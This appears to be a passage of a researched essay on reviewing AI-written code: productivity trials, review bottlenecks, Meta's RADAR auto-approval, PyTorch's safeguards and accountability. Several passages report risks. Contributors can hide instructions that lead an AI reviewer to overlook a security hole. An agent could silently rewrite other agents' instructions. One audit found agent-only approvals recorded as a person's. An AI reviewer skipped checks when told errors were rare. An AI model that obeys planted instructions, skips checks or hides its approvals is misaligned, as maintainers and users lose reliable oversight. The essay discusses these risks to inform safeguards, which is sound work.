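Skimming is sensible up to a point. In one of Lijo's examples, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one and ten minutes to fix it, while a missed error leads to ten hours of lost time. The best amount of checking is about 12 minutes per draft if 10% of drafts are wrong, and less than a minute if 1% are. In both cases, about 0.85% of all drafts go out with an error. The more accurate agent saves time, but it doesn't reduce that rate because the reviewer checks less.

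Overestimating the agent is the greater risk. If more than 8.5% of drafts are actually wrong, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of measured time per draft but loses about 34 minutes overall. A reviewer who underestimates the agent by the same factor loses only seven minutes. Overestimating is easy because an agent can build up a good record on simple jobs and then get a hard one. To be 95% confident that errors are rare enough to stop checking in this example, a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

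Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs against company filings. Three in ten briefs contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment covers one model, and the prompt stated what checking and mistakes would cost, so it isn't direct evidence about people.

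### Sixteen developers and a stopwatch

The best-known attempt to measure this with real programmers is now out of date, because it tested the tools of early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

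Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%.

Screen recordings showed that developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects well, so they could do the work quickly themselves, which limited how much time was worth spending on instructing and checking the AI. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

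The 19% slowdown is less exact than it sounds. Lijo reproduced it from METR's data but found that total hours rose by 24%. The figures differ because the 19% describes a typical task. Another standard method for small samples gives an interval that just includes zero. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the data also can't establish how often AI saved time. The share of tasks could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

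The developers' mistaken self-assessments may be the more lasting finding. They had used the tools for weeks on code they knew well, but their estimates were still off by about 40 percentage points.

### The trial developers didn't want to join

METR started again in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February:

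| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. By then, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, so some of the keenest AI users didn't take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably reduced participation further.

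Of the developers surveyed who did join, between 30% and 50% had left out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the table shows, and that is likely right. It is hard to guess how much larger, because the missing tasks are those on which developers expected AI to help, and the first trial showed how wrong their expectations could be. But the expectations had some predictive value. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large gain.

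METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials. It is also considering assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part.

Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of withheld tasks but is less realistic. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), a later randomized trial, had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code, while the others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The agent's users finished faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. Students who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand the least. The trial used an older model, GPT-4.1, and professionals may read code more carefully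 than students, but anyone who doesn't understand a change will find it harder to review.

### When review becomes the bottleneck

Professionals report similar trouble. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a November LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if people think human reviewers can't keep up.

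In the survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half had seen the number of pull requests per developer rise by at least 25% since adopting AI tools, and 67% had seen pull requests get bigger. Review had become slower for 38% and faster for 25%.

About a quarter of respondents (26%) were very confident that they understood AI-written code changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Most (58%) understood the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 22% said their organizations track the defects that reach users, so most companies lack the figure they need to judge whether delegation is worthwhile.

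Other surveys with similar findings also come from companies with something to sell. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers one commissioned by the debugging company Undo. But Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for engineers, that engineering leaders have been raising the same worry since January.

Better evidence comes from a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, which Woodruff (2026) summarizes in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Chen and Stratton compared activity records from 655 companies, with about 720,000 engineers, before and after the companies adopted coding agents.

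| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% |
| Time from opening a pull request to approval | +56.1% |
| Work spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Work spent on review | +43.4% |

The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most overloaded teams approve code without really reading it, but withdrew the claim after seeing these results. So people don't always start skimming code when agents get better, at least when companies give them time to review it. Woodruff points out that companies paying to analyze their engineering work may be unusually disciplined, and that bug reports are a poor guide to serious outages.

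### Do more agents help if there is only one reviewer?

METR's trials mostly timed one task at a time, which may understate what agents can do. Suppose the agent needs 15 minutes to fix the calendar bug. If the maintainer sits and waits, the average job takes 65 minutes instead of 50, and delegation loses time. If the maintainer starts a second agent on another bug in the meantime, the wait wastes no time. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that few studies cover this way of working.

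METR (2026) did an exploratory analysis of 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its own staff. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to do the same work without AI. Dividing that estimate by the time people spent with Claude gave savings of 1.5 to 13 times. The person with the largest saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

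METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit because the AI model tended to overestimate how long the work would have taken, and people used Claude for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. The method also counted a ten-minute period as working time only if the person typed something to Claude during it. Someone who spent half an hour reading a long patch might have added nothing to the total, so the analysis probably missed some of the time people spent checking Claude's work.

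The extra work people do with AI isn't always valuable, either. In METR's (2026) May survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the added value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

Each job still needs i + r minutes of a person's attention, however many agents are running. In the earlier example, with careful review and hand repairs, a job takes 50 minutes of the maintainer's time, so the maintainer can finish nine or ten jobs instead of eight in an eight-hour day. If the agents never failed but the maintainer still checked everything, the maintainer could finish 24. Starting a hundred agents would lengthen the queue without changing either number.

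Company data shows signs of such a queue. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites an analysis of 28 million CI runs from CircleCI, a company that runs these checks for software teams. Overall activity rose 59%, but activity on the main version of the code fell 7% for the median team. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also found that large gains in writing code shrank on the way to release. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At zero, the two must be combined in fixed proportions, so 0.25 means that more AI work can replace very little of the human work.

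Adding reviewers is harder than adding agents, because a good reviewer has to know the code. In Chen and Stratton's data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Chen and Stratton project that software output will rise 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and 341.4% if it speeds up as fast as coding. Woodruff worries about how companies will try to speed up review. They could make changes smaller and easier to understand, or they could approve them with less scrutiny, and approval times alone wouldn't show which they had done.

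## When is AI-written code merged without human review?

Some companies deal with the shortage of reviewers by no longer requiring human review of every change. The web company Vercel did this in its largest code repository, which receives more than 400 pull requests a week. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) report in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that an agent now reviews and merges that share, and that the average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. People had previously approved over half of the repository's pull requests without commenting, which may mean that they weren't reading closely or that the code needed no comment.

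### How Meta decides which changes need a person

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more detailed account of Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) system. Meta's developers were submitting 51% more changes a month than a year earlier, with AI agents accounting for over 80% of the increase, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

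RADAR first sorts changes by source. Many AI-written changes come from "runbooks", which are saved prompts for one kind of job, such as deleting unused code.

| Source of the change | Risk score needed |
|---|---|
| A fixed program that makes the same edit everywhere | None, because people approve the program itself |
| A runbook on Meta's approved list | Among the safest 50% of changes |
| Other runbooks and AI tools | Among the safest 20% |
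| A human developer | Among the safest 5%, unless the department sets another limit |

A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents (failures in live services) in the past 60 days and people rarely rejected or reverted them. Meta also limits how many changes each runbook can make in a day. An AI-written change then goes through three checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, and anything that needs an extra review.
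2. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, which gives the risk score.
3. A language model reads the code. It has to classify every edit as a safe kind, such as removing unused code or adding a test, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug, a security hole or a major restructuring disqualifies the change.

A change that fails any of the three checks goes to a person. If a change passes all three, RADAR merges it after a set waiting period, during which a person can still reject it.

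Developers' own changes go through similar checks. If a change passes, its author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. A change that passes stricter checks can skip the later review. Developers often use AI for work they submit under their own names, so some AI-written code is merged this way too.

At Meta, the deletion of an unused function could easily be merged without human review. A person would probably review the calendar fix, because it changes what the software does.

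### Does a low revert rate show that automatic approval is safe?

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Its approval rate was 60.31% after Meta relaxed a risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The changes RADAR reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the incident rate.

These are good results, but RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they should cause fewer problems whoever reviews them. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would cause incidents at more than 13 times the rate of the rest. Selection could explain much of the difference, so we can't tell from the figures whether the AI reviewer improves safety. To find out, Meta could randomly assign some eligible changes to human reviewers and compare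 the results.

The effect of the relaxed limit is also unclear, because Adams and colleagues don't give the approval rate under the old limit, and their revert and incident rates cover the whole period. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They probably mean that changes with human review took several times as long.

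Smaller companies report similar successes in less detail. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* (Bates) describes a system at the messaging company Customer.io that had no production incidents in its first 500 AI-approved pull requests. With a sample of that size, the true incident rate could still be as high as about one in 170 pull requests.

At Intercom, which makes customer-service software, AI alone approves 19.2% of pull requests, according to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* quotes Intercom's revert rates for server code, which are 0.53% for AI-written changes and 5.39% for human-written ones. These rates don't measure how well AI reviews code, because they are grouped by who wrote the change, and people may keep the harder jobs for themselves. Rewind also repeats Intercom's observation that all its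 past outages came from changes a person had approved. That is weak evidence against human review if people were approving every change at the time.

### PyTorch trusts only its own maintainers

PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning library, now has a version of RADAR called GreenLight. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that GreenLight lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's maintainers. Its approval and revert rates do not seem to be public yet.

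PyTorch (2026) set out the plan in May in its guidelines for AI coding. The tool would save time only on changes that were already easy to review, and it would not lower the project's standards. Only maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the affected files would be able to use it. A pull request from an outside contributor would still need a human reviewer, however simple it was.

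The same guidelines barred unreviewed AI-written code from the main repository but allowed it in separate experimental packages, where mistakes matter less and fixes can be released quickly. PyTorch was willing to consider one exception, for unreviewed code whose output is checked by a program that people have reviewed, the same kind of check that lets people trust a Lean proof.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI do with their own code

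Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges. An internal agent carries out more than half of all merges, but Clinton adds that human engineers own the final approval. An agent can carry out a merge that a person has approved, so the share of merges by agents doesn't show how much code is merged without a person reading it.

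Leiphone's *Anthropic 放出 Claude Ship*, a Chinese news report from late November, says that the number of pull requests merged inside Anthropic doubled in three months while the share rolled back fell by more than 40%. If both figures cover the same period, the number of rollbacks could still have risen by up to a fifth. The smaller share could come from better code, better review or more easy changes.

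Anthropic now sells Claude Ship, which can review, fix and approve pull requests. *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (Kobie, 2026) reports the company's warning that the product may miss bugs and security flaws. *Claude Approvals* (Mawer, 2026) supports the idea but objects to the permissive starting policy Anthropic offers, because it doesn't protect the files that steer a team's agents. An agent could therefore change later agents' instructions without anyone noticing. Mawer thinks automated classifiers should only ever add reviewers, a rule that would forbid most of what RADAR does.

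OpenAI has published less that can be compared with this. InfoQ reports that OpenAI describes a similar approach, in which automated systems approve some changes and people review the risky ones.

### Agents that stop before the merge

Other teams let agents do most of the work around a pull request but leave the merge to a person. PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026) describes an agent that gets a change through CI after a human reviewer has approved it. A person then gives the command to merge. If someone adds code after the approval, the agent stops by default until a person reviews it. The surrounding software also hides untrusted text from the agent, including parts of comments that a human reviewer could easily overlook, because that text could contain instructions meant to mislead the agent.

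PyTorch's guidelines give the broader reason for keeping people involved. Many people rely on the software, so its maintainers feel obliged to ensure that the code is correct and that they can understand and maintain it.

Andrew Lamb, a maintainer of the database project Apache DataFusion, has a more practical reason. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026), he writes that he still sees a lot of AI-written code that is technically correct but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom instead of the cause. The patch that adds the missing hour only where the calendar library prints its list would be an example of treating a symptom. Lamb knows of no valuable production system that agents have built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review.

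DataFusion also gets much of its code from strangers. Its open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. Meta knows which prompt produced a change and how that prompt's earlier changes turned out, but a volunteer project has no such record for a new account.

### Can agents replace human reviewers altogether?

In *The End of Code Review* (June 2026), the computer scientist Martin Monperrus argues that AI agents can now serve all the purposes of code review faster and more cheaply than people can. He lists those purposes as finding defects, enforcing a consistent style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of what is changing. He considers having agents write code and people review it a dead end, because reviewers can't keep up and end up approving whatever looks plausible.

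Monperrus's proposal is less radical than its title suggests, because people would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be responsible. It resembles RADAR, except that it would also let agents approve most new features and bug fixes.

The benchmark evidence doesn't show that AI can replace human reviewers. Monperrus points out that agents solve over 80% of SWE-bench tasks, but SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix a bug, not whether it can recognize a bad fix. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, even after METR adjusted for strict reviewing. Monperrus also cites studies in which AI review comments were about as good as people's. Those studies are more relevant, but a reviewer can write a useful comment about one problem and miss another that should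 have stopped the merge. A direct test would give AI reviewers patches that maintainers had already judged and count how many of the bad ones the AI approved.

His criticism of human review is stronger. He cites research at Microsoft that concluded reviewers rarely catch deep logical errors, and an AI reviewer only has to do better than human reviewers actually do. Meta's experts examined the incidents that followed RADAR's reviews and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. But Chen and Stratton's results suggest that people don't always stop reading code when agents write more of it.

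People also learn about code by reviewing it. Monperrus suggests that agents could write explanations instead, but nobody has to read those before a merge. Adams and colleagues think Meta has lost little of this learning so far because RADAR handles routine changes, but they expect the loss could grow as RADAR covers more.

### Does an AI reviewer miss what the author missed?

Monperrus acknowledges that a model may overlook the same kinds of mistakes in review that it makes when writing code. He recommends requiring several independent reviewers to agree, preferably ones running on different models. How much this helps depends on how similar their mistakes are. Suppose each reviewer misses one bad patch in ten. Two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would both miss only one in 100, but two that always miss the same patches would still miss one in ten.

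Using different models should help with mistakes that come from a particular model's training, but not when all the models lack the information they need. Any number of AI reviewers could approve a calendar fix that uses an outside package, while a maintainer who remembers the project's rule against outside packages would object.

Unlike a human reviewer, an AI reviewer can also be deceived by instructions that a contributor hides in a pull request's code or code comments, telling it to ignore a security hole. Monperrus writes that nobody has fully solved this problem. It is a good reason for PyTorch to limit automatic approval to trusted maintainers.

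### Who answers for a bad change?

An AI reviewer can't be disciplined or sued, so companies assign responsibility to a person. At Intercom, whoever ships the code is responsible for it. PyTorch holds the person who ran the agent responsible, even for experimental code nobody has read. These rules determine who has to repair any damage, but a person who never saw the change had little chance of preventing it.

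Responsibility also depends on accurate records. In an October 2026 audit of the start-up Bashi AI, 71 of the 263 merges that required approval had only an agent's approval, according to Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026).

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that an approval from its AI reviewer can count toward the number a project requires. The feature is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain files, and any new code cancels the approval. GitHub had earlier promised that developers would always own the merge button. That may still be true, but a person can now merge a change that only Copilot has reviewed.

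Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* advises companies that need separation of duties (nobody can both make a change and approve it) to require approval from named human owners of the code. It also advises them to keep those owners' passwords and access keys away from agents. A company can reasonably let Claude approve a spelling correction on its website and still require a person to approve changes to its payment system, so this advice can be consistent with offering a product that approves pull requests.

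### Some mistakes are easier to undo

The companies that go furthest with automatic approval mostly run their software on their own servers. If a change breaks Vercel's website, Vercel can restore the old version. Meta releases changes in stages and monitors them for problems, so it can often withdraw a bad one before it reaches everybody. Intercom's agent refuses large pull requests partly because small ones are easier to roll back, and Rewind's system checks how much a change could break and whether it can be reversed.

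The calendar library has no such protection. Its maintainers can't remove a release from other developers' apps once it's installed, and some of those apps may already depend on the new behavior. A 15-line fix to the library may need more review than a much larger change to a company's website.

Agents therefore do merge code without human review, and at Meta they do so on a large scale. But people decide in advance which kinds of changes qualify, mainly choosing ones that are unlikely to do harm and easy to reverse. An agent with a good record on one kind of job can be allowed to merge more of that work unreviewed, as happens with Meta's runbooks, even if it isn't reliable enough to handle every bug report that comes in.
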